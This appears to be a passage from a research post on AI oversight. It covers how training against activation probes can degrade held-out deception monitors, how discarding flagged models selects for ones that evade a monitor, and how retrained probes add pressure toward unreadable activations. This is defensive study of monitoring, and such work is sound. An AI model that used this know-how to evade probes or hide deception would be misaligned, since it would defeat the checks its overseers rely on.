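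A held-out monitor is less independent the more it resembles the ones used in training. In Wehner and Fritz's experiment with gradients, the held-out probes had an AUROC of 0.943 to 0.947, compared with 0.957 without the penalty. This suggests that a little of the damage may have spread to them, though the results are noisy. The held-out probes had learned from different examples of the same kind, with labels from the same classifier. A monitor with a different design and different data would be a better check.

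Developers can also select for models that evade a held-out monitor without training on it. Suppose the monitor flags 90% of harmful models and no harmless ones, and the developer discards each flagged model and trains another the same way until one passes. If half of all training runs produce a harmful model, about 9% of the models that pass will be harmful (0.05/0.55). If 99% of runs do, about 91% will be (0.099/0.109). Malware authors did much the same thing, but faster, with private scanning services. An alarm from a held-out monitor is more useful if the developer responds by changing the training method.

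During training, a developer might replace a defeated probe every 100 steps with a new one that works on the current activations. Nanda is more worried about this than about a fixed probe, because it puts pressure on the model to become unreadable to any probe of that kind. A commenter objected that if a model's activations had shifted once but remained readable, they would probably shift in a similar way again. Nanda replied that repeated retraining applies much more pressure. Training a new probe once, after the model is finished, adds no such pressure, and in Wehner and Fritz's experiment with gradients it restored most of the lost accuracy.

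Nanda also thinks the harm to later safety audits depends on which behaviour the probes are used to train. Using them to improve a model's coding style, for example, should do less harm than using them to penalise deception. A developer could train with probes for ordinary flaws and keep every deception probe for testing the finished model.
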